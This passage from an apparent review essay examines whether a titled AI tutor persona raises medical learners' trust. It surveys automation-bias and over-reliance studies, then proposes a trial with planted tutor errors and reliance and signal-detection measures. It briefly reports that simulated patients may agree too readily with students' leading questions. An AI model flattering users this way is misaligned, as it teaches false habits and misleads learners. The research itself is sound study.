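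Among the remedies, general warnings that the system can make mistakes had the weakest and most mixed effects. In an experiment with 400 people, a standing disclaimer and two other interventions each reduced over-reliance in some settings, but generally did not help people rely on right answers and reject wrong ones. Citing sources in an answer and leaving its inconsistencies visible reduced reliance on wrong answers, but explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people catch errors in three kinds of task.

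An accurate system does not guarantee accurate users either. Blanchard and colleagues cite a trial with 1,298 members of the public, in which language models working alone identified the relevant medical conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their usual resources. In that setting, a persona that made people readier to accept answers might have helped. Blanchard and colleagues also call the effect of branded interfaces understudied. In a school, the baseline would be branded too, because the text box would carry the same crest as Dr Marsh.

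### The persona's share of the error

Since people followed bad advice from an adviser with no name, face or title, a high rate of accepted errors does not show that a persona caused them. The persona's effect is the difference between the rates for Dr Marsh and for the same tutor presented as a text box, with the same questions and feedback. Suppose that, without feedback, students accepted an invented 55% of Dr Marsh's wrong answers and 48% of the text box's, the rate in Jones's third experiment. The persona's effect would be 7 percentage points, and the other 48 would remain without it. Detecting that 7-point difference would take about 800 students per version if each contributed one answer.

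Other researchers can't assume the 48% will hold in their own experiments. With no persona, people accepted 23% of the wrong advice in the medical exchanges, but they accepted it 96% of the time when an adviser with a perfect record argued for a wrong answer to a question they were unsure about. At 96%, a persona could raise acceptance by at most 4 points, so researchers might miss the effect of even a very persuasive one.

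The harm a persona could do also depends on feedback. In Jones's first experiment, which gave feedback, the share of people giving in to the consistently wrong adviser fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. A persona could slow such a fall, which would be trust resilience in de Visser's sense. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, there was no systematic fall for a persona to slow. Resilience would therefore do the most damage in a tutor that shows the correct answer after each question, while a tutor that never shows it can mislead students whatever its persona. None of these experiments varied persona and feedback together, so this is an inference.

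## What do studies of medical and nursing learners show?

Most participants in the persona experiments had no clinical training. Researchers have studied medical students, nursing students and junior doctors using simulated patients, automated feedback and diagnostic aids, but they have rarely varied the software's persona. Their studies do show what learners think of a simulated patient, how they judge an avatar's feedback, and how often they follow a wrong diagnosis from software with no persona.

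### Simulated patients

When students practise with a simulated patient, the persona's history, mood and manner are the teaching material, and the exercise works only if students go along with the persona. The risk is that they assume real patients are like the simulated one, even though they know it is software.

Students may care less about lifelike conversation than designers expect. In *It Talks Like a Patient, But Feels Different*, Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 medical students in their fourth to sixth years, all of whom had practised with human actors, and then asked them to design an ideal AI patient in three workshops. The students judged realism by whether a simulation suited what they were practising. They wanted separate modes for exam rehearsal and everyday practice, with clear rules for when the patient reveals information. Gao and colleagues conclude that "instructional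 usability rather than conversational realism alone" drives learners' trust. That causal claim is too strong, because the study neither measured trust nor compared two versions of a patient, but the findings give a reason to doubt that a more lifelike patient automatically earns more trust.

The students also criticised human actors, saying that some answered too easily and others were deliberately vague, which turned the consultation into a game. Actors also only portray patients, so matching them would not make the software true to real patients.

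Gao and colleagues then built their system, MedEasy, and had 12 other students each work through two cases. These students judged the simulation by whether the patient's answers, the examination findings and the feedback were consistent with one another. That is a sensible test, and often the only one available to a student who has never seen the disease, but a coherent case can still misrepresent how patients behave. Gao and colleagues also warn that a simulated patient may agree too readily with the student's suggestions. A student who always hears "yes" to questions like "Does the pain spread to your arm?" learns that leading questions work.

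In *When Avatars Have Personality* (Dollis, Brito and colleagues, 2025), four licensed physicians consulted two patients in virtual reality, a talkative, anxious woman with acid reflux and a reserved, calm man with dengue. Three of the four found the woman more realistic. Two said the illusion broke "in many moments" with the man, while all four said it broke only in a few with the woman. The patients also differed in sex, race and illness, so personality may not explain the difference, and four physicians are too few to settle much.

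If talkativeness makes simulated patients seem more human, those that overshare will get higher realism ratings, even though oversharing is a common fault that also makes the history easier to take.

Dollis and colleagues also generated 500 six-turn consultations and had another language model check whether the patients' replies fitted the assigned disease. They did in 87.5% of turns overall, and in 77.8% of turns for dengue and headache. If the mismatches were independent, about 55% of consultations would contain at least one (1 − 0.875⁶). They probably cluster in some consultations, which would lower that figure.

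The personalities were even less reliable. Replies from the "introverted and distrustful" patient scored 1.92 out of 5 for matching that personality and 3.18 for matching a wrong one chosen at random. A student could finish the session believing they had learned to handle a distrustful patient, even though the simulated patient hadn't acted like one.

The physicians strongly agreed that varied personalities made the training more effective. But varied personalities would not make the symptoms of simulated patients with depression more varied, since a cheerful patient and an irritable one can both report the same eight symptoms.

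Earlier comparisons of virtual and human patients are mostly of historical interest, because those virtual patients followed scripts and could answer only the questions their designers had foreseen. Learners in these studies often found actors more realistic for practising communication than mannequins or computer-based patients. Language models have removed the scripting limitation by allowing open-ended conversation. Evaluations of patients built on them still report an "empathy gap", in which the dialogue is fluent but feels different from talking to a person.

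Studies now usually find that learners' confidence improves. Most of the 17 studies reviewed by Ismail and Zafira reported gains in confidence, reflection, perceived communication skills or performance in simulations, while evidence on empathy and non-verbal communication was limited. In the pilot study *Exploration of the Role of ChatGPT in Teaching Communication Skills* (2025), students practised breaking bad news with ChatGPT. Afterwards, they trusted it more for teaching communication but not in general. This is a small example of what Lee and See call specificity, since trust grew only for the task the students had tried. But the students could not learn from the exercise whether a real patient would have reacted as ChatGPT did, so their new trust rested on how the conversation felt.

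### Feedback from an avatar

The most direct evidence on human-likeness and trust among clinical learners comes from studies of software that assesses students. In *Medical students' perceptions of AI-based feedback and feedforward on communication skills*, Bauermann, Rotthoff and colleagues (2025) showed 82 medical students a four-minute video of a consultation about a tick bite and asked them to imagine themselves as the medical student in it. On the researchers' instructions, the student in the video made obvious mistakes, such as looking at his watch. A humanlike female avatar then gave "AI-generated" feedback on his eye contact and facial expressions, followed by advice for next time, which the researchers call feedforward.

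Students who found the avatar more humanlike tended to rate both the feedback (a correlation of 0.345) and the advice (0.243) as more trustworthy. With 82 people, the first correlation could plausibly be from about 0.14 to 0.52. Taken at face value, it means human-likeness accounts for about 12% of the variation in how students ranked the feedback's trustworthiness.

This doesn't show that the avatar inflated trust, because every student saw the same avatar and nobody received the feedback without one. The correlation describes how students differed from one another, so it can't show how much each would have trusted the same words on a plain screen. The invented ratings below illustrate this for three students on a six-point scale.

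| Student | Avatar's human-likeness | Trust with avatar | Trust with text, if the avatar raises trust | Trust with text, if it has no effect | Trust with text, if it lowers trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

In all three scenarios, a researcher who collected only the first two columns of ratings would find the same strong correlation.

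The correlation may not reflect an effect of human-likeness, since some people rate everything generously. The students also rated the feedback before the avatar, so those who found the comments convincing might then have formed a better opinion of the avatar. Enthusiasm for AI seems a less likely explanation, because students' attitudes to AI correlated only weakly (0.091) with how trustworthy they found the feedback.

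One student called the avatar "definitely more trustworthy" than AI-generated text would be, but the study did not compare the two, and the student had not seen a text version.

Even if trust were proven to have risen, it would be inflated only if the feedback didn't deserve it, and the quality of the feedback is hard to judge. A program measured the student's face and gaze in the video, and a physician then turned the measurements into sentences for the avatar to speak. The students believed until the end that the feedback was entirely AI-generated, so some of their trust in the "AI" was trust in a physician's wording.

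The measurements look doubtful. According to the avatar, the student in the video made eye contact about 90% of the time overall and 40% of the time in the first two minutes. In a four-minute conversation, if the first half was 40%, the overall figure could be at most 70%. The 90% also fits poorly with the researchers' instruction to make little eye contact. The wording, which is translated from German, may have meant something else, such as that 40% of all his eye contact fell in the first two minutes. But one student repeated the 40% as the share of those two minutes spent in eye contact and resolved to do better.

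Students trusted the general advice more than the measurements (medians of 5 and 4 out of 6). They may have noticed something wrong with the numbers, or they may equally have found percentages unhelpful, as several complained. Nobody planted the oddities in the numbers as a test, so the study can't show whether a humanlike avatar made them easier to overlook.

Feedback from software with no reported persona can help students without making them more favourable to AI. In *ChatGPT versus expert feedback on clinical reasoning questions*, Çiçek, Ülker and colleagues (2025) randomised 129 first-year medical students to receive feedback from either ChatGPT or experts on three practice tests about urinary tract infections. The two groups performed about equally well overall, but expert feedback worked better for complicated cases. Afterwards, the ChatGPT group was significantly more critical of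 AI.

Borg (2026) reports a trial in which students who received AI-generated feedback scored 7.39 out of 10 in a later practical exam, against 6.68 in the comparison group. The consultant who marked the exam did not know which students had received the feedback. The higher scores suggest the feedback deserved some trust, so a persona that made students take it more seriously might help them. On complicated cases, where Çiçek's students did better with experts, the same persona could lead students to accept poorer explanations.

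### Wrong suggestions and experience

With tutors and diagnostic aids, researchers can plant errors and count how many learners follow them. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the staged mammogram experiment mentioned at the start, in which a supposed AI system with no name or face suggested how to classify each image. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy dropped most among inexperienced readers, but it also dropped sharply among very experienced ones.

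A more recent study of trainees found an even sharper contrast. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast imaging cases as written reports. Each case included a line such as "AI estimated malignancy risk: 20%" that either matched or contradicted the experts' assessment. The residents chose the next step, such as a biopsy or annual screening.

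*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested the effect of false alarms by having nine readers examine brain scans with and without an AI system that sometimes marked an aneurysm where there was none. The table shows how often each group was right, which for this study means rating a scan with a false alarm as unremarkable.

| Task | Readers | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | No AI |
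|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | Not measured |
| Mammograms | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | Not measured |
| Mammograms | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | Not measured |
| Written breast cases | Residents in years 1–3 | 77.3% | 45.3% | Not measured |
| Written breast cases | Residents in years 4–5 | 90.7% | 89.3% | Not measured |
| Aneurysm false alarms | Inexperienced | Does not apply | 23.3% | 63.3% |
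| Aneurysm false alarms | Moderately experienced | Does not apply | 46.7% | 60.0% |
| Aneurysm false alarms | Very experienced | Does not apply | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Beginners lost the most accuracy in all three experiments, but the groups were small. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), only five of the mammogram readers were very experienced, and the aneurysm percentages come from 30 readings per group.

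The last column matters for interpreting the rest. The mammogram study had no unaided readings, so the 60-point gap among inexperienced readers could mean that wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy, that correct ones raised it, or both. I suspect both, because with correct suggestions the inexperienced readers were nearly as accurate as those who averaged more than 15 years of experience.

People can also reach the same wrong diagnosis as the software without seeing its suggestion. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family physicians held 260 simulated consultations, and the software generated diagnoses in the background even when the physicians couldn't see them. When its main suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time,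 compared with 38.8% for physicians who did not see it. A study without this comparison would have counted all 55.8% as over-reliance. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant.

Seeing the software's suggestions raised the physicians' chance of including the right diagnosis among their top three from 62.3% to 74.6%. One researcher is affiliated with the company that makes the system, though the judges who assessed the diagnoses did not know which physicians had used it.

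Experienced readers were misled much less by wrong suggestions on the written cases than on the mammograms, probably because the suggestions were easier to check. A written report already describes the findings, and the false risk estimates differed from the matching ones by a median of 41 percentage points, so a resident who knew the subject could notice the mismatch. Mammogram readers had to find the evidence in the image themselves, and they had also just seen the system get ten images right.

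The residents' confidence supports this explanation. Advanced residents rated their confidence in the AI's estimate at a median of 5 out of 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong. For early-stage residents, the medians were 4 and 3. Their confidence fell far too little for them to disregard the estimate, and in malignant cases their accuracy dropped from 92% to 48%. The early-stage residents' trust had poor resolution, in Lee and See's sense, even though the AI had no persona.

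Training about AI doesn't reliably make up for this. NEJM Clinician describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training and could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose suggestions were error-free.

### When a language model helps students, and when it doesn't

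Medical students' results depend heavily on the case. In the rheumatology trial, Roemer and colleagues found that students who could use GPT-4o chose the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students with ordinary resources. The students who could use GPT-4o also did better than the model alone.

None of the students without GPT-4o recognised granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, whereas 85.3% of those with it did. In the case of the young woman with arthritis, however, the model led some students to abandon a correct diagnosis. Of the 34 students in the GPT-4o group, 25 had the right diagnosis before they consulted the model and 18 had it afterwards.

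All but one of the 34 said they would use the model again for diagnostic support. That includes at least 12 of the 13 students who ended on the wrong juvenile diagnosis, so the students' satisfaction is a poor measure of how well the tool served them.

Solan (2026), in *AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students*, describes another randomised trial, in which misleading AI explanations made junior students less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. Roemer's students were further into their degrees, could question the model as well as read its output, and had cases hard enough to leave plenty of room for improvement. Any of these differences might explain why they gained and the junior students did not.

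The two trials have opposite implications for a persona. If a tool's right answers help students little and its wrong answers hurt them, anything that makes students more accepting of its answers is harmful. If the tool is much more accurate than the students, a persona that makes them readier to follow it could raise their scores, as in the invented example with weak students.

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, a randomised trial, 186 fourth-year medical students diagnosed three deliberately ambiguous cases, then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, arguing for the other diagnosis. Half saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. According to *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*, the warning made no meaningful difference. The students also moved towards the advice less than people usually do in advice-taking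 studies. The trial paper suggests that ChatGPT's credibility was already so low that a warning could not reduce it much further.

If they are right, a persona might be able to raise trust more than a warning could lower it. Dr Marsh's title could supply some of the credibility that the name "ChatGPT" lacks, though nobody has tested this. Both diagnoses were defensible in every case, so students who changed their minds were not necessarily wrong, and the trial cannot show how well they would have resisted a wrong answer.

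Even without a persona, the format of a language model's output can greatly change how often clinicians follow its wrong suggestions. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), physicians read radiology cases with a language model's output in one of several formats. When the model was wrong, physicians who saw a list of possible diagnoses followed its top suggestion 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether its explanation was correct. Those who saw the standard format followed the model 25% to 31% of the time.

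That gap is far bigger than any effect of a name or manner on behaviour in the persona experiments. The comparison between formats is imperfect, because each came from a different instruction to the model and the model may have been wrong about different cases. But a school concerned about Dr Marsh's portrait should also consider whether the tool gives one diagnosis or five.

### No trial of a named persona

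A search of PubMed, preprints and the web found no trial that randomised clinical learners to a named persona or a neutral version of the same agent and compared their trust or reliance with the agent's known accuracy. Such a trial could be unpublished or use other terms, but if one exists, it is not a standard reference in this literature. The closest studies each lack an essential part of this design.

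| Learners | What the researchers compared | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 24 clinical psychology students | A text chatbot and a voice avatar | The same agent in both versions; known accuracy; behaviour |
| 82 medical students | Nothing, as all saw one avatar | A neutral version; known accuracy; behaviour |
| 186 medical students | ChatGPT's advice with or without a warning | A persona; cases with one right answer |
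| 68 medical students | GPT-4o or ordinary resources | A persona |

*Artificial Intelligence as a Training Tool in Clinical Psychology* (El Sawah, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in design. Every clinical psychology student practised counselling skills with two tools, one of which had an avatar, and rated both. The tools were different products, so any difference in the ratings could come from how well each one worked as easily as from the avatar's face and voice. Using both tools also encourages students to compare them. *AI-Enhanced Social Robotic Versus Computer-Based Virtual Patients for Clinical Reasoning Training* (Borg, Schiött and colleagues) compared a patient embodied in a robot with one on a computer screen. That study concerns simulated patients, which need a persona anyway.

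Research on nursing students offers even less evidence. The 2026 review *Digital affordances of AI chatbots in nursing education* identified 12 chatbot features associated with gains in interest, motivation, satisfaction or similar attitudes. Only two of the 12 involved humanlike conversation. These gains concern how students felt about learning and do not directly show whether they could tell a right answer from a wrong one.

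Outside medicine, *LLM-Powered AI Tutors with Personas for d/Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Online Learners* (2024) did compare ChatGPT with three named tutors that had personas. Learners trusted one of the three, Casey, significantly more than ChatGPT. They also placed more trust in tutors whose personas included experience in educating deaf people, which is the closest parallel in this evidence to a persona with clinical expertise, such as "consultant rheumatologist".

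But the tutors also gave different answers, and in interviews the learners tended to attribute their trust to those answers. Casey may have been rated higher because it was more useful. A few participants preferred ChatGPT because it was less like a person. One said they wanted information without feeling they were talking to somebody.

### Do findings from the public carry over to learners?

Without a direct trial, the case for over-trust among clinical learners depends partly on experiments with other people, including patients. The 2025 review *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* found four articles on humanlike AI in healthcare, all of which reported that human traits raise patients' trust. These findings are a weak guide to students, because a patient may reasonably value feeling understood, while a student needs the answer to be right.

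The most obvious difference between clinical learners and the public is medical knowledge. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports that members of the public who used language models to interpret medical scenarios did no better than a control group, whereas Roemer's students more than doubled their control group's accuracy. Knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Roemer and colleagues also gave the students a standard prompt and made them enter the complete case, so they could not leave out an important symptom.

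Partial knowledge protects some learners more than others. It helped some of Roemer's students question the juvenile diagnosis by asking about its age limit. It also gave the others a right answer they could be argued out of, which a person with no idea what was wrong would not have had.

Learners may also mistake a familiar style for accuracy. In the survey *Using ChatGPT for Clinical Practice and Medical Education* (2023), medical students were satisfied with answers that followed the textbooks and sounded authentic, while more experienced physicians spotted their faults. The survey concerns an old version of ChatGPT, but the difference between the groups is consistent with the later experiments with planted errors. A title like "consultant" would make an answer seem more authentic, so it might influence beginners more than their seniors. In the financial advice experiment, too, perceived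 human-likeness was more weakly linked to trust among people who said they knew the subject.

Learners are also assessed, and fear of judgement can lead them to rely more on a source they trust less. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes eight students who trusted human experts' answers more than an AI system's but relied more on the AI, partly because they could ask it anonymously. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but it suggests that a persona could make students rely on a tool less even as they trust it more. If Dr Marsh feels too much like a real consultant, students may become as reluctant to ask her a basic question as they would be on a ward round.

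Believing that a tutor is human may change how students explain its errors more than how they rate its help. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students rated feedback as similarly helpful and reliable whether they thought it came from a person or an AI. But one student blamed an AI's marking mistake on its limited memory, while another attributed a mistake to ordinary human error. Because two comments are too few to show a pattern, the researchers call for experiments on tutors' errors. If a persona led students to treat an error as a human slip, they might expect the next answer to be correct, whereas students who blamed limited memory would know the fault could recur.

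Unlike most members of the public, learners usually have a supervisor who can correct a wrong diagnosis before it reaches a patient. This limits the harm from each mistake, but it may not make students less willing to accept the tool's next mistake. Supervision also varies with the setting. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe supervision time and feedback in emergency departments as inherently uneven in *Large language models in emergency medicine education*. Students are most likely to turn to an AI tutor when nobody else is free to help.

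A supervisor who hears only the student's final answer cannot tell whether the student reasoned it out or copied it from the tutor. The supervisor will usually correct a wrong answer, which gives the student the kind of feedback that helped Jones's participants resist an unreliable adviser. When the answer is right, the student may conclude that the tutor is dependable.

A supervisor is not always an independent check either, since wrong suggestions often misled even the very experienced radiologists. A supervisor who sees Dr Marsh's suggestion before reviewing the student's answer may be misled by the same mistake, so forming a view of the case first gives the supervisor a better chance of catching it.

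## How can a training programme test its own persona?

A medical school that uses a tutor like Dr Marsh could run the missing trial itself. It has the students and the questions, and needs only a second version of the tutor without the name, portrait and title.

Suppose the school prepares 50 multiple-choice questions on rheumatology. Students first answer all of them alone and rate their confidence. The school then randomly assigns each student to Dr Marsh or the text box, and the tutor suggests an answer to every question with a short explanation. The suggestions are right on 40 questions and wrong on 10, in random order. Students then keep or change their answers. They do all this in one sitting so that they can't compare screens during a break.

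### Same words, different frame

The closest existing model for such a test is the politeness experiment by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*. The chatbot gave prewritten answers to 30 questions, of which 21 were correct and nine were plausible but invented. The researchers report that the 120 students chose the invented answer 25% of the time with the neutral chatbot and 20% with the polite one. They chose the correct suggestion 64% of the time with the neutral chatbot and 62% with the polite one.

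These figures fit as shares of all 30 questions, in which case students accepted about 83% of the wrong suggestions from the neutral chatbot and 67% from the polite one. They can't be the shares of wrong and right suggestions that students accepted, because the polite group could then have scored at most 0.70 × 62% + 0.30 × 80% = 67%, but it scored 69%. The polite group did better on either reading, but both groups accepted a far larger share of the wrong suggestions if the figures are shares of all questions.

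Politeness may not have caused the effect, because the researchers produced the polite answers by asking a chatbot to reword the neutral ones, which can change more than tone. One made-up polite answer, about the architect of Hearst Castle, ended by saying that the matter "warrants polite further inquiry", which invites doubt regardless of how polite it sounds. A school should therefore write each explanation once, show it word for word in both versions, and confine the persona to what surrounds it. A live conversation would be more realistic and probably more persuasive, but the two tutors would no longer give the same answers.

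Fabio, Rantuccio and Bruno (2026), in *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*, came closer to this ideal by showing 103 people 30 prepared answers in matching displays labelled "ChatGPT" or "Computer". People accepted 68.0% of the answers labelled "ChatGPT" and 63.4% of those labelled "Computer". The difference was clearest on simple sums. On the trick questions, people could not tell right answers from wrong ones under either label, so a label could not make them worse at it. The school should pilot its questions and keep those on which students sometimes catch a wrong answer.

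The best source of wrong answers is the tutor's own record, since students will meet the kinds of mistakes it has really made. It is harder to choose how often the tutor should be wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from software that was 86% accurate, but picked the reviews so that half its advice was wrong. This yields more data per person, but it tests how people respond to a much worse adviser. One wrong answer in five is a compromise between collecting more data and keeping the tutor realistic.

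### Who changed their mind?

The simplest approach is to measure separately how often students accept right suggestions and how often they accept wrong ones, because an average hides the difference. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, students' accuracy rose by 4.4% overall after AI feedback, but it rose by 13.0% when the AI was right and fell by 9.6% when it was wrong.

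Acceptance still counts students who would have given the same answer without the tutor. To remove them, Schemmer and colleagues use only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person keeps the right answer.

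Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance should both be as close to 100% as possible. In the hotel experiment, highlighting the words behind the software's verdict raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, a borderline significant increase, and left relative self-reliance at about 70%. Trust ratings hardly changed (4.45 against 4.40 out of 7), so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the change in reliance.

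Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, applied both measures to 46 physicians answering dermatology questions. Relative AI reliance was 64.3% and relative self-reliance 64.6%. When physicians thought a cited source supported the model's answer, they adopted 77% of its right answers, compared with 34% otherwise. But they kept their own right answer against wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92% otherwise. The researchers did not vary the citations at random, and physicians already convinced by an answer may have read its sources more generously. Still, a persona could plausibly have the same effect, raising relative AI reliance while lowering relative self-reliance.

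The study also shows why a school should plant errors rather than wait for them to occur. Physicians gave a right first answer and then received wrong advice in only 48 of the 736 decisions, about one per physician. In the school's trial, a student whose first answers are right half the time would provide about five such cases from ten planted errors.

Neither measure counts cases where a student's first answer is wrong and Dr Marsh suggests the same wrong answer. These cases matter in teaching because the student now has a consultant's apparent agreement. Confidence ratings before and after the advice would show whether the student had become surer of the wrong answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, reports that research on how valid they are in different fields is still limited.

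### Gullible or unable to tell?

Signal detection analysis turns the two acceptance rates into measures of sensitivity and bias. Sensitivity is *d*′ = *z*(right answers accepted) − *z*(wrong answers accepted), where *z* converts a rate to a z-score. One measure of bias is the criterion, *c* = −½ × [*z*(right answers accepted) + *z*(wrong answers accepted)]. A negative value means the person leans towards accepting.

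In the invented example, the criterion falls from −0.51 with the neutral agent to −0.95 with the persona, while sensitivity falls only slightly, from 1.53 to 1.39.

Whether the shift in *c* does harm depends on the tutor's reliability, *r*. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, and the usual assumptions of signal detection theory hold, the best criterion is ln[(1 − *r*)/*r*] / *d*′.

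| Version | *d*′ | *c* | Best *c* if the tutor is right 80% of the time | Best *c* if it is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral agent | 1.53 | −0.51 | −0.90 | −0.26 |
| Persona | 1.39 | −0.95 | −1.00 | −0.29 |

With the better tutor, students using the text box are too cautious and those using Dr Marsh are about right. With the worse tutor, both groups are too trusting, Dr Marsh's students much more so. A school that considers accepting a false statement worse than rejecting a true one should want a criterion closer to zero than the table gives.

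A student who accepts all ten wrong answers has an acceptance rate of 100%, for which *z* is infinite. Fabio and colleagues avoided this by adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11.

### How many students?

Take the gap in the invented example, 40% against 60% of wrong answers accepted, and plant one error per student. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs

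*n* = 7.85 × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 0.20² ≈ 95 students,

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², the factor for that threshold and that power.

Now suppose the school also wants to know whether disclosure, for instance of the tutor's error rate, halves the gap, to 40% against 50%. This takes four groups, with and without the persona and with and without disclosure. The quantity of interest is the difference between two gaps, which is 10 points:

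*n* = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.25) / 0.10² ≈ 760 students in each group.

The number is eight times larger because the effect is half the size, which quadruples the number, and the estimate includes the uncertainty of four rates instead of two, which doubles it again.

Planting more errors per student reduces these numbers, though not in proportion, because a student who falls for one error is more likely to fall for another. With *m* errors per student and a correlation of *ρ* between one student's responses, the numbers are multiplied by [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]/*m*. The table assumes an invented *ρ* of 0.2.

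| Planted errors per student | Students per group to detect 40% against 60% | Students per group to detect that disclosure halves the gap | Total for the disclosure question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 760 | 3,040 |
| 5 | 34 | 275 | 1,100 |
| 10 | 27 | 214 | 856 |
| 20 | 23 | 183 | 732 |

A class of 80, split into two groups of 40, can test the persona itself if each student meets ten errors. But if *ρ* is 0.5, each group needs 52 students and the class is too small, so a pilot should estimate *ρ*.

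The same class is too small to answer the disclosure question. Split into four groups of 20 students, it could reliably detect only a change in the gap of about 28 points or more, even with unlimited planted errors. The whole gap is 20 points, so the test would probably miss the effect of a disclosure that eliminated the persona's influence. Eleven such classes, pooled across schools or years, would be enough with ten errors each.

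A programme can easily make the mistake of counting answers as if each came from a different person. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis*, calculated that they needed a sample of 182 and collected 270 responses, but all of these came from nine radiology residents. Each resident used all three ways of working, which partly cancels out differences between residents, but nine people are too few to support firm conclusions about residents in general. The kind of statistical model Fabio and colleagues used avoids this mistake by allowing for differences between students and between questions.

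### What to compare with what

The school can use the trial to choose between designs. Prompt feedback has the strongest evidence, from the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but it also made people defer more to an adviser with a good record, and a school's tutor will usually have one. The trial should therefore compare feedback after every question with feedback at the end of the session, and plant at least one error late, after a run of right answers.

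Telling students the tutor's measured accuracy could increase their trust without helping them calibrate it. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which information about a system's accuracy increased reliance on it. Students who are told that the tutor is right on 80% of questions have a reason to accept more of its answers, but they still can't tell which 20% are wrong. In the terms above, the figure could move *c* without improving *d*′. Accuracy by topic might improve both, because it shows students where to be careful. Blanchard and colleagues call such targeted information promising but say that the evidence is limited, so a programme could usefully compare the effect of one overall figure with that of a figure for each topic.

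To test the effect of the title, the school could compare "Dr Marsh, consultant rheumatologist" with "Marsh, AI tutor", keeping the portrait and the answers the same. There is little direct evidence on this, although Jones and colleagues cite a long line of research in which people relied more on human sources described as credible. The school need not wait for the result before dropping the title, because the software holds no medical qualification and the title misinforms students whether or not it changes what they accept.

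There is a reason to drop the persona for the debrief, though apparently no trial has tested this. The Stanford politeness experiment suggests that people are kinder to a machine when they answer it directly, and students may be slower to dispute a mark from a character who has just encouraged them. The school could give every student the same written feedback, presented to half of them as coming from Dr Marsh and to the other half as an unsigned report, and plant an error in it, such as praise for a question the student never asked. Students who read attentively could spot the error without medical knowledge, so comparing how many in each group notice it would show whether the persona makes students read less critically.

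### Teaching something false on purpose

Planting errors means that a school deliberately tells its students things that are wrong. Ambiguous cases like those in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* would avoid this, but they cannot reveal over-reliance.

Using the tutor's real errors is easier to defend, because learners would meet them in ordinary use anyway, with nobody there to correct them. It still requires consent and prompt correction.

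A programme could use the procedure Jones and colleagues followed. They told participants in the consent form that the study involved some deception and that a full explanation would follow, and warned them in the instructions that the adviser might not always be correct. Afterwards, they told participants what the adviser had been instructed to do and listed every question with its correct answer. Such a warning will probably make students more careful than usual. Since both groups read it, the comparison between Dr Marsh and the text box remains fair, but acceptance rates may be lower than when students study normally.

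Medical students also depend on the people running the trial for their grades, so someone outside the teaching staff should recruit them and hold the data. No result should reach an examiner, and students who decline to take part should get the same questions and explanations as participants.

Ten planted errors give far more information than one, but they can also leave a student with up to ten false beliefs. If the errors are spread over a term and corrected only at the end, some will go uncorrected for weeks. Correcting them after each session avoids this delay, but the feedback changes how students treat the tutor next time. It is simpler to plant all the errors in a single session. Afterwards, a teacher or a plain document should explain why each planted answer was wrong and say that Dr Marsh and her qualifications are invented. A short test a week later, without the tutor, would show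 whether any student still believes a planted answer and needs to have it explained again.
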